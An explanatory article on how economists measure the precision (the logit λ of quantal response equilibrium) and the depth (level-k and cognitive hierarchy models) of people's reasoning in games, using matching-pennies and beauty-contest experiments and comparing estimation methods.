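# How Precisely and How Deeply People Reason in Games: Rationality Parameters and Levels of Reasoning in Experiments

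## What do the rationality parameter and the level of reasoning measure?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one person's gain depends on other people's choices. Economists have tested its predictions on people almost from the start. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) recount in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised a game in 1950 and had the same two players repeat it more than a hundred times to show that the outcome the theory predicted was unlikely.

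People's choices in such experiments still depart from the predictions, often in the same direction across laboratories. Economists describe these departures with two kinds of number. The rationality parameter, λ (lambda), also called precision, describes how strongly choices respond to expected payoffs. The level of reasoning counts the steps of thinking about what others will do that lead to a choice. Both numbers are defined within models, and it helps to know what the standard theory assumes when interpreting them.

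### Best response and Nash equilibrium

Each player in a game chooses a strategy and receives a payoff that depends on everyone's choices. A player's belief assigns a probability to each thing the others might do, and a strategy's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. The best response to a belief is the strategy with the highest expected payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. These strategies may be mixed, meaning that a player picks at random with fixed probabilities.

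As Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) point out in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, this definition assumes both that players maximize exactly, given their beliefs, and that their beliefs match what the others actually do. A person can satisfy one assumption and violate the other, for example by reasoning carefully from a wrong idea of the opponent, or by predicting the opponent perfectly but choosing carelessly.

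People do not always choose the best response to their beliefs, and their beliefs are not always accurate. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) had 110 students play a family of games with two options for each player. In the second part of the experiment, the students also stated, before choosing, how likely it was that a randomly selected opponent had picked a given option, and they could earn money for accurate reports. Students in one role chose the best response to their stated belief 64% of the time, and students in the other role did so 85% of the time. Students foresaw the direction in which play would shift from game to game, but their typical belief was biased relative to what opponents did. Beliefs also varied when a student stated them five times for the same game without feedback, with the highest and lowest answers 23 percentage points apart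 on average. A stated belief is an imperfect record of what someone thinks, so some of the apparent failures to maximize may be reporting errors. Friedman and Ward argue that reporting error cannot be the whole explanation, since changes in a student's stated belief predicted changes in that student's choices.

### The logit rule

Psychologists dealt with inexact choice before economists did. In the experiments behind Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s and Duncan Luce's in the 1950s, people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger, and their answers became erratic when the difference was small. In its simplest form, Luce's rule sets the probability of picking an option equal to its intensity divided by the sum of all the intensities. Economists can replace intensities with expected payoffs, but the rule then doesn't work when payoffs are negative, and it gives different probabilities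 when the same bonus is added to every payoff. With payoffs of 3 and 2, the better option has a probability of 3/5, or 60%. Adding 10 to both payoffs lowers that probability to 13/25, or 52%, although the difference between the payoffs is still 1.

Exponentials cure both defects:

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b))

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of option a, the sum runs over all options b, and λ is zero or positive. This is the logit rule. Economists use the term quantal response for any choice in which a person picks better options more often, but not always. When two options have expected payoffs that differ by x, the person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λx)). The table gives this probability for several values of λ and three values of x.

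| | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| λ = 1 | 55% | 73% | 95% |
| λ = 5 | 73% | 99% | almost 100% |
| λ → ∞ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At λ = 0 the player ignores payoffs and picks uniformly at random. As λ grows without limit, the choice becomes an exact best response. In between, mistakes occur, but expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. For this reason λ is not an error rate. A player with λ = 1 picks the worse option 45% of the time when it costs 0.2 and only 5% of the time when it costs 3. (Since λ multiplies payoffs, its value also depends on the units in which the experimenter counts them.)

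A low λ does not necessarily mean that a player makes mistakes. Suppose that each option's payoff includes a disturbance, such as a passing mood or taste, that the player feels but the experimenter cannot see, and that the player always picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a bell-like distribution called the double exponential, the logit rule follows exactly. λ is then inversely proportional to the size of the disturbances, so a player who never errs can still have a low λ. λ therefore measures how closely choices follow the payoffs that the experimenter set, whatever causes the deviations.

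Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that a model of this kind can reproduce any behaviour in any one game if the disturbances can be distributed differently for different options. Goeree and colleagues reply that requiring all options to share one distribution rules out whole ranges of behaviour. For example, no value of λ makes someone choose the worse of two options more than half the time.

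### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, one player's noise changes what is best for the others. If my opponent sometimes errs, my expected payoffs change, so my choice probabilities change, which in turn changes my opponent's expected payoffs. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) defined a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a fixed point of this process. If we compute every player's expected payoffs from the choice probabilities in a QRE and put those payoffs through the logit rule, we get the same probabilities back. Every player in a QRE responds noisily and has correct beliefs about the others, including their noise. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists and that QREs approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes.

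A game from a 1995 experiment by the economist Jack Ochs shows how this works. It is a lopsided version of matching pennies, in which the row player wins when the two choices match and the column player wins when they differ. Each cell of the table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row plays U with probability p, and column plays L with probability q. Row expects 4q from U and 1 − q from D. Column expects 1 − p from L and p from R. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because whoever loses would rather switch. Both players must therefore randomize, and a player who maximizes exactly will randomize only when both options have the same expected payoff. Row's payoffs are equal when 4q = 1 − q, so q = 1/5. Column's are equal when 1 − p = p, so p = 1/2. In the Nash equilibrium, row plays U half the time and column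 plays L one fifth of the time.

In this answer, row's prize of 4 has no effect on how row plays. The prize enters only the condition that fixes column's probabilities, so if it were raised to 40, column would choose L even less often and row would still choose U half the time. Real row players, however, respond to their own large prize by choosing U more often than D, which economists call the own-payoff effect.

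The QRE of the same game comes from applying the logit rule to both players at once. In terms of odds, the two conditions are:

p/(1 − p) = exp(λ(5q − 1))

q/(1 − q) = exp(λ(1 − 2p))

For most values of λ, only a computer can solve the QRE equations, but *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) gives a case with an exact solution. When λ = (7/3) ln(5/2), or about 2.14, the QRE is p = 5/7 and q = 2/7, as one can check by hand.

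The first condition to check is row's. If column plays L with probability 2/7, U is worth 4 × 2/7 = 8/7 to row and D is worth 5/7, so U is better by 3/7. Multiplying this difference by λ gives (7/3)(3/7) ln(5/2) = ln(5/2), whose exponential is 5/2. The odds that row plays U are therefore 5 to 2, a probability of 5/7, which is the value the check began with.

If row plays U with probability 5/7, L is worth 2/7 to column and R is worth 5/7. The gap is again 3/7, this time in favor of R, so the odds of L are 2 to 5. Column therefore plays L with probability 2/7, and both conditions hold.

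The mechanism behind these numbers is as follows. Column ought to avoid L, but noise keeps column playing it more often than one time in five. That makes U worth more than D, so row leans towards U. Column sees the lean coming and shifts towards R, though not so completely as to wipe out U's advantage. Solving the conditions at other values of λ traces a path from pure randomness to the Nash equilibrium:

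| λ | Row plays U | Column plays L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 2.14 | 71% | 29% |
| 10 | 57% | 21% |
| → ∞ | 50% | 20% |

At every finite λ above zero, row plays U more than half the time. If row played U half the time or less, column would find L at least as good as R and play it at least half the time. U would then be by far the better option for row, so row would play it more than half the time, contradicting the assumption.

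Ochs's subjects behaved roughly in this way for most of the experiment. Over three blocks of 16 periods, the row players chose U 53%, 57% and 61% of the time, and the column players chose L 37%, 39% and 30% of the time. Both roles deviated from the Nash prediction in the direction QRE predicts, though row players chose U less often than the 5/7 in the worked example. In the last four periods, U fell to about 46%, which is inconsistent with QRE at any finite λ, but four periods are little evidence.

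### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

In the other family of models, players reason step by step and stop, and their beliefs depend on where they stop. Georganas, Healy and Weber describe a player's level as the number of times the player iterates the best response before choosing.

A level-0 player does not think about the other players, and modellers usually assume that such a player picks uniformly at random. A level-1 player best responds to the belief that everyone else is level-0, a level-2 player to the belief that everyone else is level-1, and in general a level-k player to the belief that everyone else is level k−1. Most players above level-0 are therefore wrong in believing that they reason exactly one step further than everyone else.

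Researchers often allow for some error when they define levels of reasoning. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) defines a level-1 player as one whose beliefs lie within a distance η of uniform and whose strategy lies within η of a best response to those beliefs. Setting η = 0 gives the exact definition. The level-2 definition allows the same tolerance in both beliefs and strategy.

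In these models, level-0 may exist only as an idea in the heads of higher-level players, and that idea can be wrong. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) tests this with a variant of the 11–20 game, in which players receive the amount they pick, from 11 to 20, plus a bonus if it is exactly one less than their opponent's. Economists had assumed that a level-0 player takes 20, the largest sure amount. The researchers inferred players' reasoning from their messages to a teammate. Those who described an unreflective opponent put 70% of the weight on 20 and the rest mostly on 19, 18 and 17. The choices of actual level-0 players differed significantly from those beliefs (p = 0.043), though the sample included only 21 stated beliefs. In the beauty contest, where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, beliefs about level-0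 players did match their behaviour.

In Ochs's game, a level-1 row player expects L and R with equal probability. U then has an expected payoff of 2 and D one of 1/2, so the player chooses U. A level-1 column player expects U and D with equal probability, so L and R both have an expected payoff of 1/2. Camerer and colleagues assume that players choose between tied options with equal probability.

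A level-2 row player expects the column player to pick L half the time, and again chooses U. A level-2 column player expects the row player to always pick U, and chooses R. A level-3 row player expects R and switches to D, while a level-3 column player still expects U and stays with R.

Level-4 plays D as row and L as column, level-5 plays U and L, and level-6 plays U and R, the same as level-2, so the sequence repeats from there. In this game, more steps of reasoning don't bring a player closer to the Nash equilibrium, whereas in the beauty contest each step does. A single choice is also weak evidence of a player's level, since a row player who picks U could be at level 1, 2, 5 or 6.

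A player's level may also change during an experiment. Friedman and Ward's experiment included Ochs's game with all payoffs multiplied by 20. Across the family of games that includes it, row players chose the level-1 option less often after the experimenters began asking players to state their beliefs. A control group that never stated beliefs showed no such change. Friedman and Ward's best guess is that the question prompted some players to think further, towards level-3.

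The cognitive hierarchy model changes one thing about level-k. A player at level k believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels, 0 to k−1, in their true relative proportions. To say what the proportions are, Camerer and colleagues assume that levels follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level k is:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

The single parameter τ (tau) is the average level in the population. The ratio of level-k players to level k−1 players is τ/k, which falls as k rises. Camerer and colleagues justify this by arguing that each further step requires more working memory, which is limited. They found that a τ of about 1.5 describes play in many games. At that value, 22% of players are level-0, 33% level-1, 25% level-2 and 13% level-3, and the rest are at higher levels.

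In Ochs's game with τ = 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model makes the same predictions as level-k up to level-2 but differs at level-3. A level-3 row player expects column players to be a mixture of 8 parts level-0, 12 parts level-1 and 9 parts level-2. Level-0 and level-1 column players play L half the time and level-2 players never do, so L has a probability of 10/29, or about 34%. This is well above the one fifth at which the row player would be indifferent, so the player still chooses U.

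| | Row, level-k | Row, cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5) | Column, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | U | U | L or R, half each |
| Level-2 | U | U | R |
| Level-3 | D | U | R |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, beliefs become more accurate as a player's level rises, because a high-level player ignores only the few players at the same level or above. Beliefs do not improve in this way in the level-k model, where a level-5 player assumes that everyone else is level 4, although few players are.

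Across all levels, the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 predicts that 89% of row players choose U and 28% of column players choose L. The prediction for L is close to what Ochs observed, but the prediction for U is far too high, since his row players never chose U more than 61% of the time in any block. The model mainly describes first encounters with a game, whereas Ochs's subjects played repeatedly and saw the results. That difference does not seem to explain the gap, because Friedman and Ward gave no feedback and found choice frequencies statistically indistinguishable from Ochs's.

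### Noisy choices, wrong beliefs, or both

Players in a QRE have correct beliefs but make noisy choices, whereas level-k and cognitive hierarchy models assume wrong beliefs and exact or nearly exact choices. The quantal level-k model (QLk) allows for both wrong beliefs and noisy choices, because each player has a level and responds to that level's belief through the logit rule.

In Ochs's game with λ = 1, a level-1 row player in QLk still believes that column chooses at random, and so still prefers U by a margin of 1.5, but plays it 82% of the time instead of always. A level-2 column player who anticipates this noisy play chooses L 35% of the time instead of never. As the level rises, the probabilities converge to 72% for U and 39% for L, which is the QRE for λ = 1. At λ = 2.14 they never converge but keep cycling from level to level, as they did without noise. Goeree and colleagues note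 that a QRE is sometimes, but not always, the limit of such a sequence.

Stahl and Wilson (1994), in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, studied what people assume about their opponents' reasoning. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, defined five types of boundedly rational player, who differ in their model of the others and in their ability to find the best option given that model. Rosemarie Nagel's beauty-contest experiments and McKelvey and Palfrey's definition of QRE were also published in 1995. The cognitive hierarchy model followed in 2004. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, credit Stahl and Wilson's 1995 paper with first combining noisy responses with the belief that others reason less.

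Rogers and colleagues also showed that a more general model includes both families. In this model, λ measures skill and varies from person to person, and players can underestimate the skill of others. QRE is the special case in which everyone has the same λ and knows it. The cognitive hierarchy is a limiting case in which everyone except the random players chooses a best response, taking only lower types into account.

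The meaning of the estimates depends on the model, because a model that rules out one kind of error, in beliefs or in choices, attributes it to the other. For example, a level-3 row player in Ochs's game who expects R and plays D is making an exact best response to a mistaken belief. In a QRE, beliefs are correct by definition, so an economist who fits one must count this choice as a noisy response to the true odds and will estimate a lower λ. This matters in practice, since unsteady beliefs mattered as much as unsteady choices when Friedman and Ward separated the two sources of noise in their data.

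## How are these numbers estimated from people's choices?

Experiments record choices but not λ or levels of reasoning, so economists estimate these by finding the values that would have made the recorded choices most probable. For λ, they must compute an equilibrium for every value they try, because in a QRE each player's choices depend on everyone else's. A person's level is difficult to estimate because they may have made only a few choices.

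### Fitting λ along the curve of equilibria

McKelvey and Palfrey used maximum likelihood. In Ochs's matching-pennies game, every value of λ implies a probability p that row chooses U and a probability q that column chooses L. If row players chose U a times and D b times, and column players chose L c times and R d times, the logarithm of the probability of these data is, apart from a constant:

a ln p + b ln(1 − p) + c ln q + d ln(1 − q)

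As λ rises from zero, the pair (p, q) moves along a curve from random play to the Nash equilibrium. The estimate is the λ at the point on the curve where the sum is highest. Because a single λ must fit two observed frequencies, the data rarely lie exactly on the curve.

Finding the curve is the hard part. McKelvey and Palfrey tried values of λ on a grid. Newer programs start at λ = 0, where everyone plays at random, and follow the curve in steps. At each step they use the curve's direction to guess the next point, then correct the guess. Bland and Turocy report that following the curve takes about 20 minutes on a typical computer for an auction with two bidders, 50 types of bidder and 100 possible bids.

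In games with several Nash equilibria, the curve can have separate pieces, and a program that starts from random play follows only one of them. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes a random search over strategies that heavily penalizes those far from solving the QRE equations. This search can get stuck on the wrong piece. With invented data for a game of Chicken, in which each player hopes the other will give way, three searches settled on a λ of about 0.4 and a fourth settled on 3.17. The fourth fitted the data far worse, so a researcher comparing several searches would discard it, but one who ran only a single search might not notice the problem.

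### The shortcut, and how far it can go wrong

A quicker method avoids the curve. Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu, who applied it to auction data in 2005, reasoned that players in a QRE have correct beliefs, so the observed frequencies of play are good estimates of what each player believed. An economist can therefore compute each option's expected payoff against the observed play, hold these payoffs fixed, and pick the λ whose logit probabilities best fit the observed choices. Bland and Turocy list 15 papers that used this method, including one by each of them.

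When the observed play lies exactly on the curve, both methods give the same λ. Bland and Turocy tried both on Ochs's data, which rarely lie on it. They used McKelvey and Palfrey's rescaled payoffs, in which column's prize of 1 counts as much as row's prize of 4. (On this scale, row plays U at most about 62% of the time in any QRE, which is much closer to what Ochs's row players did than the 5/7 that came from the unscaled payoffs.)

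| Periods | Row chose U | Column chose L | λ from the curve | λ from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.856 | 1.007 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.568 | 1.518 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.306 | 3.344 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | ∞ | 0 |

The methods nearly agree in the two middle blocks, where play was close to the curve. In the first block, U was worth more than twice as much as D against the column players' actual play, but row players chose it only 53% of the time. The shortcut gives a low λ for this block because row players responded weakly to a large difference.

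In the last four periods, one method gives perfect precision and the other gives pure randomness. Given column's actual play, row's expected payoff was 4 × 0.285 = 1.14 from U and 0.715 from D. Given row's actual play, column's expected payoff was 0.545 from L and 0.455 from R. U and L were the better options, but players chose each less than half the time. With any λ above zero, the predicted share for each is more than half, so the shortcut's best fit is λ = 0.

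The curve method compares the same data with a curve on which row never plays U less than half the time. Row plays U exactly half the time only at the curve's two ends, which are random play (L at 50%) and the Nash equilibrium (L at 20%). Column players chose L 28.5% of the time, which is closer to 20% than to 50%, and the most probable point on the curve is the Nash equilibrium, where λ is infinite.

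Neither answer is much evidence of how carefully people chose, because near this equilibrium the options pay almost the same, so even a very careful player has little reason to prefer one. Many more periods would not fix the shortcut's problem. If row plays U slightly less than half the time and column plays L slightly more than a fifth of the time, the shortcut gives λ = 0, however close play is to the Nash equilibrium.

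Bland and Turocy also simulated bids in a two-bidder auction with a known λ, drawing 200 samples for each case. When the true λ was 16, the median estimate was 16.1 from the curve and 12.9 from the shortcut. When they changed the values that bidders could place on the item, with λ still at 16, the shortcut's median rose to 15.0. An experimenter who compared the two auctions with the shortcut could wrongly conclude that bidders were noisier in one of them. The shortcut usually underestimated λ in these auctions but overestimates it in some other games, so no simple correction works. Bland and Turocy conclude that in two-player games the shorter computing time almost never justifies using the shortcut.

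### Assigning a level to each person

The simplest way to estimate someone's level is to find the level whose predicted choice is closest to the choice they made. In a beauty contest where the target is two thirds of the average, if level-0 players guess 50 on average, levels 1, 2 and 3 guess 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. A guess of 35 then counts as level-1 and a guess of 21 as level-2. The predicted guesses get closer together as the level rises, so an error of a given size is more likely to put someone at the wrong level when their level is high. People can also match a level by luck, since someone who guesses at random between 0 and 100 will land within 2 points of one of these three numbers about 12% of the time.

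Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, made it much less likely that a person would match a rule by luck by having each person play 16 different games. In each game a player had a range of permitted guesses and tried to come close to a multiple of the partner's guess. Suppose Ann may guess from 100 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times Bob's guess, while Bob may guess from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times Ann's. If Ann is level-1, she expects Bob to guess 600 on average, the middle of his range, and guesses 420. If she is level-2, she expects Bob to guess 390, which is 1.3 times the middle of her range, and guesses 273. At level-3 she guesses 382, and in the Nash equilibrium she guesses 210. Because the ranges and multiples differ from game to game, each rule predicts a different series of 16 guesses.

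Of the 88 people in the main experiment, 43 guessed within half a point of the same rule's prediction in at least 7 of the 16 games. Twenty of them matched level-1, twelve level-2, three level-3 and eight the Nash equilibrium. Each game allowed hundreds of different guesses, so this many matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

A plain logit rule describes these people badly because it gives nearby guesses similar probabilities. If someone makes the exact guess their level predicts in ten games and misses widely in six, a λ high enough to explain the exact guesses makes the misses almost impossible. Costa-Gomes and Crawford instead assumed that a person makes the exact guess with some probability and otherwise makes a logit choice over the rest of the range, where guesses with higher expected payoffs are more likely. They estimated the level, the probability of an error and λ separately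 for each person.

### Estimating the share of each level

Most experiments collect too few choices per person for this, so researchers often estimate the shares of the levels in the population instead. In a mixture model, each person has one level throughout, and the probability of the person's whole series of choices is:

π₀P₀ + π₁P₁ + π₂P₂ + …

Here πₖ is the share of level-k players in the population and Pₖ is the probability that a level-k player would make exactly these choices. The likelihood is the product of this expression across people, and the researcher picks the shares and the λ that maximize it.

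With λ = 1, a level-1 column player in Ochs's game chooses R half the time, and a level-2 player chooses it 65% of the time. If a column player chooses R in 8 of 10 rounds without feedback, those choices are about four times as probable for a level-2 player as for a level-1 player. If the two levels are equally common and there are no others, the probability that this player is level-2 is 80%. If level-1 players are twice as common as level-2 players, it falls to 67%. The estimate for one person therefore depends on everyone else's choices, which are used to estimate how common each level is.

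Bland's *Application*, a worked example of such an estimation, first fits the model separately for each level because Stan, a statistical program, does not accept parameters restricted to whole numbers. In a cognitive hierarchy, the Poisson distribution determines the shares of players at each level from a single parameter, τ, so the shares need not be estimated separately. Chui, Hartline and Wright's *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) estimates τ and λ together in a version of this model with noisy responses. This does not require solving for an equilibrium, since each level's choices follow from those of the levels below.

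A mixture model places everyone in one of the types the researcher listed, even people who reason in some other way. Costa-Gomes and Crawford checked for missing types by treating each person's 16 guesses as an extra type and testing whether it explained other people's guesses better than the listed types did.

### When different levels make the same choice

In Ochs's game, row players at levels 1, 2, 5 and 6 are predicted to make the same choice in every round, so more data from that game would not tell them apart. The guessing games are designed so that each level predicts a different number.

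The problem also arises in models without a level-0 player. *Non-equilibrium behavior in games* (2018) studies people who reason only by ruling out, step by step, strategies that could never be best. Someone who has taken no steps may choose any strategy, so a choice that fits one step of reasoning may come from a person who took one step or none. The paper explains how to estimate the number of steps despite this ambiguity.

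Another solution is to record players' expectations as well as their choices. In Ochs's game, a row player at level 1 or 2 expects the other player to choose L half the time, while one at level 5 or 6 expects L for certain. Asking players what they expect would separate the low levels from the high ones, though not level 1 from level 2. Stated beliefs also let researchers estimate λ from how players respond to their own expectations, without assuming those expectations are correct. Gill and Rosokha similarly use choices and beliefs together in repeated games. But asking may change how people play, as it seems to have done in Friedman and Ward's experiment.

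Costa-Gomes and Crawford hid the ranges and multiples on the screen until a player chose to see them, and recorded what each player looked up. Level-1 players need only their own multiple and the partner's range. Level-2 players also need the partner's multiple and their own range, so someone who never looked at the partner's multiple cannot have worked out the level-2 guess. Looking at a number is weaker evidence that a player used it, since people may look at numbers they don't use. Together, the guesses and searches indicated that most people understood the games and tried to earn as much as they could, but many had oversimplified ideas of what their partners would do. This suggests that wrong beliefs caused many of the departures from equilibrium, which would be hard to tell from choices alone.

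### How the assumed level-0 affects the estimates

Every estimate of a level counts steps from a starting point that the researcher chose, which Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) call the anchor. In the beauty contest, the same guess of 33 is one step from an anchor of 50 but two steps from an anchor of 75, so a researcher who picks the wrong anchor gets everyone's level wrong.

Some games are less sensitive to the anchor. In the 11–20 game, a level-1 player who expects the opponent to pick 20 picks 19 to collect the bonus of 20. A level-1 player who expects the opponent to pick at random also picks 19, because it earns 19 plus a one-in-ten chance of the bonus, or 21 on average, while picking 20 earns 20.

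Hide-and-seek games are at the other extreme. One player hides a prize in one of several labelled boxes and the other chooses where to look. If level-0 players choose at random, every box is equally good for hiders and seekers at level 1 and above, so the model predicts no pattern. Real players favor some boxes, and seekers find the prize more often than equilibrium predicts. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri accounted for this by assuming that level-0 players are drawn to conspicuous labels. Wolff (2017) points out that a level-k model needs assumptions about both level-0 and the distribution of levels to make predictions, and describes the choice of level-0 as the central innovation of Crawford and Iriberri's paper.

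A level-k model can fit many patterns of choices if the researcher picks the anchor, the assumed level-0 behavior, after seeing the data. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How portable is level-0 behavior*, tested whether one anchor could serve several games. Their subjects played coordination, discoordination and hide-and-seek games with the same labels. If level-0 behavior depends only on the labels, it should be the same in all three games. This assumption leads to predictions that hold whatever people find conspicuous, and the data did not match them. The researchers also showed that accepting a level-k model because a plausible version reproduces the main patterns in such data carries a high risk of accepting a false model.

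### Can quantal response equilibrium be wrong?

Estimating λ raises a similar question about the disturbances that economists add to payoffs. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007, in print 2008) proved the result mentioned earlier, that QRE can match any play in one game if the disturbances are unrestricted. Their proof constructs the required disturbances and is short when there are two options.

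Suppose that, against the others' observed play, option A pays 1 less than option B, but a player chooses A 90% of the time. Suppose also that only A's payoff has a random disturbance, equal to +1.5 with probability 90% and −13.5 with probability 10%. The disturbance averages zero, because 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.1 × 13.5. When it is +1.5, A is ahead by 0.5 and the player chooses A. Otherwise the player chooses B, so the player chooses A exactly 90% of the time. The same construction works for each player and for any frequency strictly between 0 and 100%. With these disturbances, each player's response to the others' observed play matches his or her own observed play, as a QRE requires.

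Requiring A and B to have the same distribution of disturbances does not prevent this if the disturbances can depend on each other. For example, B's disturbance could be uniform between −6 and 6, and A's could be 1.2 higher, with values above 6 wrapping round to the bottom of the range, like hours on a clock. Both disturbances are then uniform over the same range. A's advantage of 1.2 outweighs the payoff gap of 1 unless A's value wraps round, which happens with probability 1.2/12, or 10%, so the player again chooses A 90% of the time.

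Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit in one game is informative only to the extent that the added assumptions rule something out, not that QRE is false. With no restrictions on the disturbances, QRE would perfectly fit even the last four periods of Ochs's game.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey reply that almost every application assumes disturbances that are independent and identically distributed across options, which excludes both constructions. Their *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005) drops the disturbances and puts conditions directly on the choice probabilities. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs. An option must become more likely when its own expected payoff rises, and options with higher expected payoffs must be more likely than options with lower ones.

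The last condition alone rules out most outcomes in Ochs's game. Row must play U more than half the time, for the same reason as in a logit QRE. R is then better for column, so column plays L less than half the time. U must also be better for row, which requires column to play L more than a fifth of the time. These outcomes make up 15% of all possible pairs of frequencies. They include the frequencies in Ochs's first three blocks but not those in the fourth.

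Researchers still disagree about whether the restrictions describe people or are only convenient. Haile and colleagues argue that similar options may well have similar disturbances and that larger payoffs may come with larger disturbances, either of which would violate the usual assumption. They favor tests that compare games. One can rank the options by how much their expected payoffs rose from one game to the other. If the disturbances keep the same distribution, the total probability of choosing the top options in this ranking, however many one counts, cannot fall. This test needs no assumption about the distribution's shape, but the distribution may not stay the same when the stakes change.

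### Testing the logit form

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum ran a test of this kind on a series of matching-pennies games in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019). They rejected QRE for the pooled data, but for more than half of the individuals they could not reject quantal response.

That test assumed that people's utility was known. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, used the data to determine both the distribution of the disturbances and how much people value money. They recruited 100 students in Vienna, 50 for each role, who each played 200 rounds of matching pennies against changing opponents. One prize for each role varied from round to round among the 20 even numbers from 10 to 48, giving 400 possible games. The students were paid for one randomly chosen round and earned €19.18 on average, including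 €5 for showing up.

Changing the opponent's prize doesn't change a player's own payoffs, but it changes how the opponent plays, and therefore how much better one of the player's options is than the other. By recording the player's choices as this difference varies, researchers can trace the player's response curve without assuming its shape. They can then trace the curve again with a different prize for the player. If QRE is right, the two curves must coincide.

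The researchers rejected QRE for the pooled data under every set of assumptions, but with 10,000 choices per role, a test can detect small departures from the model. On a scale where 0% is random choice and 100% is the best fit any model could achieve, QRE with a flexible distribution of disturbances scored above 90%. The logit form fitted less well, both on the data used for estimation and on people left out of the estimation.

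The data strongly rejected the logit form. The estimated disturbances were small or very large more often, and moderate less often, than under a logistic distribution of the same variance. A mix of careful and careless people would produce this shape even if each person followed a logit rule, with λ differing between people. The students also leaned towards the option at the top of the screen, as if it paid about €3 more than it did. The usual estimates of λ don't allow for this lean, so they count it as noise or as a response to payoffs.

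The researchers then tested each student separately. Assuming logit disturbances and a value of money proportional to the amount, they rejected quantal response for 70% of students. Relaxing either assumption lowered the figure to about 50%, and relaxing both lowered it to 30%. Differences in λ between people therefore can't be the full explanation, since the logit form also failed for some students when tested individually. The 30% is probably somewhat too high, because in simulations with 200 choices per person the test wrongly rejected 8% to 13% of true quantal responders instead of the intended 5%. In these tests the researchers used the other role's observed play instead of an equilibrium, as Bajari and Hortaçsu did. This shortcut is less of a concern here, because the aim was to test whether each student responded to what opponents actually did, and the researchers estimated the opponents'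 play from thousands of choices.

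## How many steps do people reason in beauty contests?

In a beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to p times the average wins a prize. Everyone knows p, which is usually 2/3 or 1/2. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investors to readers entering a newspaper competition to pick the faces that other readers liked best. Each further step of reasoning leads to a different number, so a guess can show how many steps a player took.

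With p = 2/3, players who start by assuming an average guess of 50 reach 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 in one, two and three steps. After n steps the guess is 50 × (2/3)ⁿ, which takes ten steps to fall below 1 and never reaches 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. If everyone guessed the same higher number, any one of them could win alone by guessing a little lower.

A player can also approach 0 by ruling numbers out. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and a higher guess makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and so on through 29.6 and 19.8. Starting at 50 gives different numbers, so researchers can use data from a contest with p = 2/3 to tell which way people reason, but with p = 1/2 both methods give the same numbers.

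### First guesses in the laboratory

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports the experiment that made the game famous. Each group of 15 to 18 people played four rounds with a single value of p, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. In the first round, players knew nothing about each other.

| p | Players | Average guess | Median guess | One step from 50 | Two steps from 50 |
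|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 27.1 | 17 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2/3 | 67 | 36.7 | 33 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 4/3 | 51 | 60.1 | 66 | 66.7 | 88.9 |

Guesses clearly depended on p, so most people were not picking numbers at random. The guesses were also far from equilibrium. Nobody guessed 0 when p was 1/2 or 2/3, and when p was 2/3, about one person in ten guessed above 67, which the first step of the ruling-out argument excludes.

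Nagel drew an interval around each step to count how many people had stopped there. For p = 2/3, the intervals for zero to three steps were 45–50, 30–37, 20–25 and 13–16. In the sessions with p = 1/2 and p = 2/3, almost half of all guesses fell in the intervals for one or two steps, and only 6% to 10% were at three steps or more. Starting the count at 100 instead of 50 did not fit the data for p = 2/3 or 4/3.

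Guesses were significantly more concentrated in these intervals than expected by chance, but the intervals are wide. For p = 2/3, they contain 24 of the 38 whole numbers from 13 to 50, so a person choosing at random in that range would usually pick a number in one of them.

### Other groups and other rules

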